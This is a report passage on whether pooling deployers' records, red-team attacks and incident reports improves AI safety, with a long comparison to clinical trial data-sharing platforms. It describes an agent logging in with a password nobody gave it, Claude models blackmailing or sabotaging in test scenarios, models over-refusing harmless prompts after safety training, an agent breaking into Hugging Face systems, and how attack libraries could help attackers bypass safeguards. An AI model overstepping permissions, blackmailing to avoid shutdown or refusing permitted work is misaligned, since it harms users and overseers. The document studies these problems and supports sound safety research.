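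The agent's 180-step log contains the employee's instructions, the system prompt, every file the agent opened, every action it took, and the password. It also contains tenants' names and descriptions of their homes. The log still does not fully explain the failure, because any reasoning the model wrote down may not reflect why it used the password.

To share the case, the property manager would write a structured report listing the model and version, any fine-tuning, the agent's tools and permissions, the sequence of events, the harm and the repair. It would leave out the names and the password. An analyst could then count how many members' agents had used passwords that nobody gave them. But the report might record only that an employee had requested an invoice, and then nobody else could discover whether the words "sort it out today" had pushed the agent to overstep.

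An engineer could use the report to build a reusable test with a fake billing system and a dummy password. The agent passes if it asks for permission and fails if it logs in. Microsoft's PyRIT and RAMPART tools help testers turn incident findings into repeatable tests like this, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

One run of the test proves little, since an agent may act differently each time. If it logs in during 6 of 50 runs, the estimated failure rate is 12%. If a repaired version never logs in during 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The test also lacks the hundreds of other files and unfinished tasks found in a real office, and a model that recognises an artificial setting may behave better there than in a real one.

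The engineer could also write a detection rule that flags any login with a password the company did not issue to the agent. Deployers could apply it immediately, whichever model they run. But because the rule uses almost none of the context, it would flag logins that an employee had approved and miss an agent that overstepped in another way, such as by cancelling a repair that the employee only wanted it to check.

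In a training example, the prompt would be the record up to the moment the agent found the password, and the rejected answer would be the login. A person or another model would have to write the preferred answer, which might ask the employee whether the agent may use the password. This pair leaves out the plumber's complaint and how often the failure occurs. It also turns one company's rule into a general lesson. Another company may keep passwords in a shared folder so that its agent can use them, and a model trained on the pair without the system prompt could become needlessly hesitant there.

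A developer could reduce this problem by generating variations with different tasks and permissions, including some in which the agent should log in. It would need to keep some variations out of training and test on those, because a model trained on the test scenario may pass without learning to respect permissions elsewhere. Only experiments can show how far such training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

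### The danger of a library of attacks

Red-team records are harder to share safely than the property manager's report, because a prompt that one deployer uses to test its model may let an attacker get past another's safeguards. A large library would be more dangerous than scattered examples because it would show which attacks work on many models and save attackers much of the trial and error.

Security researchers often wait for a software supplier to issue a patch before they publish a flaw. Waiting works less well for AI. Krell points out that agent failures often have no patch and no fixed signature to search for. And because old copies of open-weight models stay in use, a published attack could keep working for years.

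The library would be far more useful for attacking systems that somebody else runs, such as a bank's assistant or an agent with access to a company's files, than for getting harmful answers from a model on one's own computer, since people can already download versions without safeguards. The deployers that a pool is meant to protect would therefore bear much of the risk from a leak.

The usual answer is tiered access, which gives each group only what it needs. The public might see counts of failures, broad categories and recommended defences. Member deployers could submit their models to a testing service and receive the results without seeing the prompts. A few vetted researchers and developers could work with the attacks themselves in a secure environment that records what they do. The Frontier Model Forum and SAFE already separate confidential from public material. The Forum, for instance,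 plans to share some tools and resources that it considers too sensitive to publish.

Tiered access has drawbacks. A deployer that learns only that its model failed 8% of the tests may not know what to fix, so the service would also need to describe the type of failure and suggest a remedy. Small deployers have the fewest testers of their own, but they would find it hardest to get through vetting. A restricted library can also leak. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face has said an AI agent broke into its systems and reached some internal datasets and service credentials.

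A pool could limit the damage from a breach by storing less. It needs the attack and a verdict on the answer to measure whether a safeguard works, but it does not usually need to keep the harmful answer. It could also warn the hosts of affected models about a new attack and give them time to adjust their filters before sharing it more widely. Deployers that run a model on their own premises would need the same warning, but nobody has a complete list of those using open-weight models.

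## Does training on pooled data make models safer?

Researchers have published some figures on whether sharing data makes models safer, mostly from experiments on public datasets, but the Frontier Model Forum gives none. A pool might help by providing more data, or by drawing the same amount of data from more sources. Either advantage could also make a model more popular with users without making it safer, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

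### Does more data help?

The nearest thing to a trial of pooled red-team data is a study from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers merged nine public collections of dangerous requests, removed duplicates to leave 2,949, and disguised these with many styles of jailbreak to produce 61,830 prompts. They put the training prompts to four open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Whenever a model gave an unsafe answer, they paired it with a safe answer from a different model and used direct preference optimisation to train the first model to prefer the safe one.

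The test used only topics and attack styles not in the training data. The attack success rate (the share of attacks that draw an unsafe answer) fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 examples. At cloud prices, the training cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

These results are more encouraging for safety training than for large pools, since a deployer with its own testers could plausibly collect 2,000 examples alone. Larger amounts also made some models refuse too many harmless prompts. After nearly 4,000 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added other public data to reach 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder set. The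 largest Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000 examples. No single amount of pooled data will suit every model, and anyone training on it needs to count needless refusals as well as successful attacks.

For preference data, selection appears to matter as much as volume. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. One of their reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model they tested had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. They attribute the gain to careful curation as well as scale.

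Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, combined the best parts of five public preference datasets. Their mixture had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the largest of the five, yet it gave the highest average score on all eight models they trained. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.0 with the mixture and 54.0 with the best single dataset. A stricter selection of 170,000 pairs scored only 54.2. Most of the gain came after they put back 20,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics, code and information seeking, so filtering too strictly can remove useful data from a pool.

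Neither result shows that merging sources was the cause, because both teams changed the number of sources and the quality of the data at the same time. Djuhera and colleagues' 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not whether a model resists attacks or refuses harmful requests.

### Do more sources help?

To find out whether breadth matters, researchers have to keep the amount of data fixed. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this to test breadth of users. They started with conversations from WildChat, which has no ratings, and had an AI model read each user's next message for signs of satisfaction with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After filtering, the full collection yielded 186,000 usable reactions.

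Peng and colleagues built pairs of training sets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on more users scored consistently higher. This is the best available evidence that a broader pool beats a narrower one of the same size. But all the users were talking to the same free chatbot, and they may differ from each other much less than the customers of a bank, a hospital and a tutoring company do. The test also combined chat, mathematics, code and safety, so the gain may have little to do with safety.

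The evidence on attacks is mixed. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on one to twelve attack styles and one to six topics. Greater variety sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models that send each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Training on one type of attack gave partial protection against others, while training on a mixture gave near-perfect defence and generalised better to unfamiliar attacks. The experts that mattered for safety differed between attacks but overlapped. For any two attack types, 31% to 38% of the experts that mattered for either mattered for both, against about 7% expected by chance. A plausible explanation is that training on one attack repaired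 the shared experts and left the others vulnerable, but this may not apply to models without experts, such as the four that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained.

Mixing data from different sources can also make models less safe. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six open-weight models on preference pairs built from 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the answers. They then tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results averaged over the six models.

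| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Original dataset's human-labelled choice | Original dataset's rejected answer | 26% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% |

With only 100 requests, small differences for any one model could be luck, but training on the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. The choice of answers barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

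Wang and colleagues think that when every preferred answer in the mixed pairs comes from GPT-4o, the model can learn to recognise GPT-4o's style without learning what makes an answer safe. In their data, a simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly. Matching the answers' length, formatting or relevance did not solve the problem, so the telling difference must be subtler.

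Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also borrowed their safe answers from other models, and attacks on the models they trained still succeeded less often. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared the recipes with each other, not with the models before this training, so borrowed answers may help, but less than a model's own. This suggests that a pool should share the prompts and the reasons for each verdict, and let each developer generate new answers with the model it wants to improve.

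### Popularity and safety

Arena has given some developers far more data than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of its contests among 243 models. A developer can collect the prompts sent to its own models, so they used each developer's share of the contests to estimate its share of the data. OpenAI received about 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Private testing added to the imbalance. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

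Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained to the organisers about how rarely its model appeared. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and objects to a figure of 8.8%, which leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues' two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is largely about which models to call open. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to label scores provisional after extensive private testing.

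Singh and colleagues then estimated how much the Arena data helped. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with the same number of training steps but different proportions of Arena data. The rest of the training data came from Cohere's own mix of instruction, multilingual, mathematics and code examples. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects that is unrelated to Arena. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

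| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the experiment's well-known "112%" gain. The total amount of data stayed the same, so the gain came from replacing other data, and it did not carry over to MMLU. Repeated prompts may be part of the reason, as Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

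LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by an AI judge rather than human votes, so the experiment does not establish a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard as a stand-in because its rankings closely match Arena's. The experiment still suggests that data from a particular group of users makes a model much better at that group's prompts. That improvement would be much more useful to deployers whose customers resemble the pool's than to other deployers, but neither test measured safety.

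Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to search 148,715 ordinary user conversations from WildChat for signs that the user was pleased or annoyed. About 12.8% contained some. When a user complained, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a better answer, which was paired as the preferred answer with the one that had provoked the complaint. This produced 20,281 preference samples. Shi and colleagues also made versions in which the model being trained wrote both answers.

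They trained three small open-weight models on the samples. Microsoft's Phi 3 went from winning 15.4% of its comparisons on ArenaHard to 32.4%. But it also reached 30.5% after training on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better answers without any user feedback, so most of the improvement did not depend on real users' complaints. The samples' advantage over UltraFeedback on this test was even smaller for Llama 3 (32.9% against 32.6%), but larger for Qwen 2 when it wrote its own answers (36.1% against 29.2%).

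Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 prompts from people whose conversations were not in the training data. Comparing two versions of Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred the WildFeedback version 45.5% of the time and the UltraFeedback version 38.8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The WildFeedback version's advantage therefore extended to new users, though again users of the same service. The experiment included no safety benchmark. Shi and colleagues warn that users may ask for unfiltered answers. They therefore instructed the models to keep the preferred answers safe, but admit that this precaution is not foolproof.

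Peng and colleagues measured the damage such feedback can do. They corrected the labels in 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, where users had complained about a proper refusal. The smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases when trained with the corrections, but in only 28.5% without them. The uncorrected model was more accurate on prompts that deserved a helpful answer, at 97.0% rather than 72.0%, because it had learned to favour compliance almost everywhere. Treating every thumbs down in a pool as correct could therefore weaken a model's safeguards while making its users happier, a risk familiar from the flattering GPT-4o update.

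### Incident records as training data and as tests

An incident record describes a real failure, so it seems an obvious thing to train on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried something similar with fictional incidents. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests that offered them an unethical way to achieve a goal. In one test, an AI agent about to be wiped finds evidence of an engineer's affair and can use it to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime.

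The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data brought it to about 1%. Yet training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

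Training worked better with a quite different dataset, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Data quality mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

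This suggests that training directly on pooled incident records could be a poor use of them. A model may learn to avoid the recorded situation but keep the tendency behind it. The developer would also lose a way to detect that tendency, because the model would now pass any test based on the record. Kutasov and colleagues cite this as a reason such training is risky. They make an exception for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak, where training on the failure itself is sensible.

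Suppose a pool held 200 reports of agents that exceeded their permissions, including the property manager's agent that logged in with a password it had found. A developer could keep these reports as tests and write training material about the principle, such as conversations in which an employee asks whether it is all right to borrow a colleague's login. If the developer wanted to train on some of the reports, it should reserve all the reports from certain deployers for testing. A random split could put one of two nearly identical incidents in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model could then pass the test by remembering the incident it was trained on.

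Having few incidents is also less of a problem for testing than for training. Fifty incidents are very few to train on, but a developer can run fifty tests hundreds of times each on every new version. The main doubt is how widely the findings apply, because Kutasov and colleagues used one company's models and made-up scenarios. They warn that other developers may get different results.

### Does AI feedback make human pools redundant?

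Much of the evidence above suggests that AI-generated data and feedback may make pooled data redundant. Claude wrote the advice conversations that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model, resisted attacks better than models trained on human-labelled pairs. In *WildFeedback*, adding real users' complaints to GPT-4's judgements improved results only a little. AI can now do some of the research as well. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised post-training fixes for ten known alignment failures.

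A pool that produced only a large stock of ordinary preference labels would therefore be hard to justify. Careful human judgements still seem to add something, though. Liu and colleagues had people check a small share of their data, then showed the AI annotators similar human-labelled cases before each decision. When they tested the process with different parts removed, they found that the human annotation mattered. But these were trained annotators who followed a strict protocol and checked facts with a search engine, which is very different from users clicking thumbs down.

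The stronger case for deployers' data is that it can show how often failures happen in use. An AI model can write 10,000 scenarios in which an agent misuses a password, but those scenarios don't show whether this happens once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million. Deployers can find out, provided they also count the tasks that went well, and they can check whether a failure became rarer after an update. Anthropic says that its evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in the real world, and that it did not test whether the agents' fixes survive extensive further training. The ten failures the agents worked on also had to be discovered first.

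Real use also reveals situations that developers didn't think to cover. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of Claude's misbehaviour to safety training that still consisted almost entirely of chat after people had begun to use the models as agents with tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. A pool could reveal such a shift in use early, because deployers' records include the tools and instructions that their models receive.

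### The experiment that would decide it

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on several deployers' records and tested it on another deployer's. Eleven deployers of the same open-weight model could run such an experiment. Each would contribute 20,000 records, including the system prompts. The researchers would set one deployer's records aside for testing and train copies of the model on four different training sets.

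| Training set | Records | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer | 20,000 | How far does a deployer get alone? |
| Equal-sized pool | 2,000 from each of ten | Do more sources help? |
| Full pool | 20,000 from each of ten | Does more data help? |
| AI-generated | 20,000 | Are deployers' records needed at all? |

The model being trained should write the answers in every set, since Wang and colleagues' results show how much answers from other sources can distort a comparison. The researchers should repeat the single-deployer training with each of the ten deployers, in case one resembles the test deployer. They should then repeat the whole experiment until each of the eleven has been the test deployer.

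The researchers would measure safety by how often unfamiliar attacks succeed, how often the model refuses needlessly under the test deployer's own rules, and how often it fails tests built from that deployer's incidents. They should report users' ratings separately, so that higher ratings could not hide a loss of safety. They would need about 900 independent attacks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 20% and 15%. Adding attacks would not make up for having few deployers, because pooled data that helps one hospital may do nothing for a law firm.

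If the equal-sized pool beat the single deployers, even a large company would benefit from joining. If only the full pool beat them, a company with enough records of its own could manage without the others, and pooling would mainly benefit small deployers. If the pool did worse than the single deployers, the deployers' preferences might have conflicted. If the AI-generated set did as well as the rest, deployers could share tests and failure counts without sharing their conversations.

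A cheaper trial could begin now, using WildChat, Arena and compar:IA in place of three deployers' data. Their users differ enough for this to be a reasonable test of whether preferences carry over from one service to another. But the collections lack the system prompts and incident records that the safety measures would need.

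## What have clinical trial data-sharing platforms achieved?

Since 2013, drug companies have let outside researchers analyse the records of individual trial participants through organisations that vet each request. The companies shared some of deployers' current worries, since the records describe real people and competitors could profit from them. Their experience gives an idea of how much data a pool might obtain and how long it might wait for that data.

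### Why companies began to share

Trial sponsors, usually drug companies, used to publish only averages and keep the participant-level data (the record of each person in the study) to themselves. Outsiders could not check the averages or investigate new questions, such as whether a drug worked less well in older patients. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) argues that people trust trial results more when someone independent can verify them, because sponsors have so much money at stake.

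In 2011 the device maker Medtronic began working with Yale University on data from all its published and unpublished trials of a protein used in spinal surgery. Yale commissioned two independent analyses and in 2013 offered the data to other researchers. This work became the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018). GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) opened ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com for its own trials in May 2013, and other companies joined in January 2014, according to *Data Sharing One Year Later* in Applied Clinical Trials. Vivli, a later platform, now lists more trials than either of these two.

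Regulators and journals also pressed for data sharing. The European Medicines Agency decided in 2010 to release documents it received from companies, and in 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing their clinical reports. It planned to publish participant-level data too, but Siebert and colleagues found no date for doing so. The American and European industry associations jointly committed to responsible sharing in 2013. Since then, many leading medical journals have begun to require a data-sharing statement, and *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* make sharing a condition of publication, according to *Discoverability of information on clinical trial data-sharing platforms*. However, *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2023) found that no American or EU regulation required companies to share participant-level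 data from drug trials.

### One request, from search to publication

The platforms use controlled access, so only approved applicants can use the data, for a stated purpose and under a signed agreement. Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether several cancer drugs cause more side effects in women than in men. On Vivli, the researcher searches for suitable trials and submits a research plan. Vivli staff check that the form is complete and that the team includes a qualified statistician. The companies that ran the trials check whether they can supply what the plan needs, and a panel judges the plan's scientific merit. Requests for some companies' trials skip one or more of these steps.

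The researcher's university then signs a data use agreement. Vivli has already settled the terms with the companies, so it does not negotiate them. The companies anonymise the data, if they have not already done so, and upload it to a secure workspace, a remote computer where the team runs its analysis. A basic workspace is free for a year and then costs $12 a day.

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's *Data Sharing Agreement* guide lists the terms researchers accept. They may use the data only for the agreed purpose, may not download it or try to identify anyone, and must report safety concerns immediately. They must publish within a year of finishing the analysis. If the work leads to an invention that affects the sponsor's products, the sponsor may use it free of charge.

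For four proposals submitted to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com in 2021, researchers waited an average of 5.5 months for data, according to the site's *Metrics* page. *Opening clinical trial data*, written by researchers who had submitted four earlier proposals, describes the process as time-consuming and demotivating.

The three platforms differ most in how much power they leave to the companies.

| | Vivli | YODA | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com |
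|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, with an independent panel if the company has chosen to use it | YODA; the company checks whether suitable data exist | The company first, then an independent panel run by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity |
| Where the data stay | Vivli's cloud workspace; researchers can ask to bring in other data | A secure platform for Johnson & Johnson's trials, with occasional exceptions | A workspace hosted by the software company SAS; some sponsors may send data directly |

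Under Vivli's *IRP Charter* (2025), the independent panel reviews only requests for data from members who opt in. At ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a company can reject a proposal before the panel sees it if the proposal competes with the company's own publication plans, and researchers cannot appeal the panel's decision, according to the site's *Review of Requests* page. YODA's reviewers do not know who is applying or who is funding the work. They ask outside experts for help if they cannot verify a proposal's merit, and YODA publishes its decisions, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* guide.

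Siebert and colleagues tried to re-analyse trials that had supported European drug approvals, and found that access can depend greatly on who judges the request. A journal had already peer-reviewed their plan, and YODA released data from three trials, but Pfizer refused a request made through Vivli, citing insufficient scientific merit. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* page lists five Pfizer studies and one Regeneron study that the companies withheld from this project on that ground. A company is a poor judge of whether its own trial merits re-analysis, because the results can embarrass it. Deployers would also be tempted to block studies of their own models' failures if each could veto them.

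### How much researchers use the platforms

Researchers made little use of the platforms at first. A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute studied ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, YODA and a smaller initiative called SOAR up to the end of 2015. The three offered 3,255 trials and had received 234 proposals, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Researchers had requested only 505 of the trials, signed agreements for 113 projects and published the results of one. Reviewers rejected just 12 of the 177 proposals that met the basic requirements, according to Clinical Research News' *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (2016), so strict review was not the main reason for the low use. The institute's director thought too few researchers had heard of the platforms.

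Use has grown considerably since then.

| Platform and date | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three early platforms, end of 2015 | 3,255 | 234 | 113 with signed agreements | 1 |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, spring 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 projects published |
| Vivli, 1 October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

YODA had approved 431 proposals by January 2025, which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) put its approvals at more than 800 by its annual meeting in October 2025, up almost a third in a year.

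Vivli counts 1,054 approved requests, 865 withdrawn and 281 denied, along with others still in progress or under revision. These add up to more than the total of 2,233 requests, so some must fall into several categories, perhaps because a researcher asked several companies for data and only some agreed. Requests outside the approved category therefore did not necessarily fail. Researchers may also have withdrawn for reasons other than impatience. At YODA, some withdrew because the data could not answer their question or their software would not run on the platform.

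One project can produce several papers, and recent projects have had little time to produce any, so 646 publications from 1,054 approvals does not amount to a 61% success rate. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com gives a clearer picture because it tracks each proposal. Of its 757 proposals, 374 got as far as having data ready, and 129 had led to a publication. Some of the rest were still under way. The US heart institute's older repository had a similar record, with publications from 30% of the 370 requests it received between 2000 and 2016, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*.

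By August 2018, YODA had given 82 projects access to trial data, but researchers had abandoned 19 of them because they were too busy or lacked the statistical skills to work on the secure platform. YODA now checks every year whether each project is still active. The organisers of a pool of deployers' records would need to budget for analysts as well as storage, especially if they wanted to serve small organisations.

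Publication counts are also a poor measure of whether outsiders are checking companies' results, one of the original aims. In the Duke study, only five of the 113 projects set out to validate a trial's main finding. Siebert and colleagues later identified 88 publications based on data from Vivli, YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, and three were re-analyses. One of these contradicted the original report on the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. Most researchers use the data to ask new questions. Publication counts would also miss any benefit from companies reporting their trials more carefully because they know someone might check.

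YODA de-identifies trial data only when someone requests it. By 2018 researchers had requested 68% of the trials it listed, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared data in advance. Ross and colleagues credit YODA's practice for the difference. The comparison makes YODA look better than it should, because YODA first listed the trials it expected to be popular and added others on request. Even so, a pool that prepared data only on request could avoid paying to clean thousands of records that nobody wants.

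### How much of the data researchers can get

The platforms' counts leave out trials that companies never listed. Researchers conducting a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, start with every trial relevant to their question and then try to obtain the data, so their success rates are a better guide to how complete a pool would be.

Nevitt, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval*, examined 760 meta-analyses published between 1987 and 2015 that had sought participant-level data. Only 188 (25%) were known to have obtained all of it. The true share may be higher, because a third of the 760 did not report enough to tell. Among the 503 that did, the share was 37%. Nevitt and colleagues found no clear improvement over the years.

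Completeness fell steeply as the number of studies grew. Of the meta-analyses with two to five eligible studies, 71% obtained all the data, compared with only 6% of those with 21 to 30. The most common specific reasons for gaps were that the original investigators were unreachable, declined to share the data, or had lost or destroyed it. A pool of twenty deployers would probably have gaps even if each deployer were fairly cooperative.

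Hopkins and colleagues had more success with recent trials of cancer drugs. They asked 16 companies for data from 91 trials and received it for 70, covering more than 45,000 patients, after a median wait of 123 days. But they had originally identified 203 trials and asked only for those that the companies had confirmed as eligible for sharing, so they obtained data from 34% of the original set.

The companies' reasons for withholding the other 21 trials were varied:

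- concerns about the planned statistics (seven trials)
- overlap with information already public (four)
- continuing work with regulators (four)
- joint development or sale of the drug (four)
- no reason given (two)

In the first two groups, the companies made the decision themselves, without an independent panel.

The datasets that companies did share also had gaps. Six of the 70 lacked data on overall survival, a basic outcome in cancer research, and companies had removed some or all information about race from ten. Twenty came without the clinical study report, which explains how the company ran the trial. Hopkins and colleagues thought that some companies had removed more than was necessary to protect privacy. Full sharing was evidently possible, since two companies that each received more than five requests supplied everything without removing any key variable.

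Siebert and colleagues had much less success, obtaining data from 10 of 62 trials after a median of 253 days. They had chosen the trials at random from those supporting recent European approvals, without first asking which were available. Thirteen of the 52 missing trials were unavailable because an extension of the study was still running. Companies may also be less willing to help with a re-analysis than with a meta-analysis. But 40 of the 52 missing trials belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy, so a deployer's promise to contribute would likewise be weak evidence that it will share its records.

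The Infectious Diseases Data Observatory (IDDO) in Oxford had to deal with much older data when it built a platform for trials of visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. The platform obtained data from 31 of 147 eligible studies, according to *Data retrieval and harmonisation for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Dahal, Singh Phulgenda and colleagues, 2026). For the other 116, the investigators had retired (42 studies), had lost the data (30), did not reply (22), could not be traced (17) or could not establish who owned the data (5). IDDO could not recover data from any of the 63 studies published before 2000.

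Of the 31 studies, 27 came from members of the platform's own scientific committee, who had shared them during a pilot phase. Invitations to the investigators behind the other 120 studies brought in only four more. A pool may therefore get most of its data from the organisations that help to design it, so its organisers should recruit them before settling the rules.

IDDO then had to harmonise the data by converting each study to a common format with the same variables, units and definitions, which took a median of 633 days per study. Money was short, the common format was still under development, and staff often had to wait for answers from the original investigators. Staff raised 53 queries about 22 of the studies, over 77 email exchanges. Even Medtronic's trials, which all came from one company, used different formats and needed recoding. Kelley and Kelley (2016), in *Retrieval of Individual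 Participant Data for Exercise Meta-Analyses*, cite estimates that a participant-level analysis of 12 ovarian cancer studies cost at least five to eight times as much as combining the published averages.

### What pooling did for malaria treatment

Sharing trial data can be worth the expense. IDDO grew out of a network that pooled data from malaria trials. According to *The development of a global research agenda and individual participant data platform* (Singh-Phulgenda, Dahal and colleagues, 2025), the network's analyses provided evidence for World Health Organization recommendations on how to dose a leading malaria drug in children and how to treat malaria in pregnancy.

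Single trials of such diseases are usually too small to show why a treatment fails. In leishmaniasis, for example, about 3% to 5% of treated patients relapse. A trial with 100 patients would have about three to five relapses, too few to show whether young children or people on a low dose are at greater risk. Pooled data on 10,000 patients would include about 300 to 500. Deployers have the same difficulty explaining rare model failures.

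Participant-level data also let researchers correct for inconsistent definitions. Malaria trials had defined malnutrition in so many ways that nobody could sensibly combine their published results. With the original records, researchers could apply one definition to every patient and then examine how malnutrition affected treatment. If deployers each shared only a count of "unsafe answers", an analyst would have the same problem and could not recount the answers under one definition.

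IDDO also gives contributors more say than most platforms. They can decide on each request for their data themselves or leave the decision to an independent committee, currently chaired by a research programme linked to the World Health Organization. Either way, they can join the new analysis and its publication. Nevitt and colleagues found that meta-analyses offering authorship were more likely to obtain most of the data they sought, although this may be because well-organised projects are more likely to do both.

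### How far the comparison with deployers holds

A trial's protocol sets out in advance who can take part, what staff will measure and when, and which outcome will count as success, so an analyst can see when a patient has missed the six-month check-up. Deployers have no such plan by default. Users rate answers when they feel like it, and deployers judge refusals by different rules. The leishmaniasis data took nearly two years to harmonise even though they came from planned studies, so deployers' unplanned records could take longer.

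Medical researchers can also find out which trials they are missing. Hopkins and colleagues knew that they had 34% of the relevant trials because the labels of approved drugs identify the trials behind them. No comparable list covers deployers of open-weight models, so a pool could not calculate what share of those deployers, or of their incidents, it had captured. The missing deployers might also differ from the members. In the leishmaniasis project, the median study that IDDO obtained had 226 patients, and the median missing study had 81. A pool could easily include the large, well-run deployers and miss the careless ones whose users most need protection.

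Deployers also face less outside pressure. A company that wants to publish its trial in *The BMJ* has to share the data, but journals have no such leverage over a bank that doesn't submit papers about its chatbot. The incident-reporting laws described earlier apply to few deployers and mostly to severe harm. Drug companies shared data inconsistently even under pressure from journals and regulators, so a pool that relied on goodwill alone would probably do worse.

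Drug companies often refuse to share data while a trial is running. When the trial ends, its staff clean the data and close the database. A deployer's records, however, keep accumulating while the model, its instructions and its filters change. A deployer that waited until its service had ended would contribute nothing useful, so the pool would have to take regular snapshots.

Delay would also do more damage to pooled AI data than to trial data. A trial of a malaria drug may remain informative for decades, but preference data becomes less useful as developers replace their models. If deployers' records took 123 days to arrive and 633 more to harmonise, they would be over two years old before anyone trained on them. Attacks and incident reports would stay useful for longer, because old models stay in use.

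On the other hand, deployers' data are much cheaper to produce. A sponsor has to recruit patients, treat them and follow them for months or years, while a deployer's users generate conversations every day. The leishmaniasis collection lost much of its data because investigators had retired and files had gone missing, but a pool of deployers could ignore old logs and start with next month's records in an agreed format.

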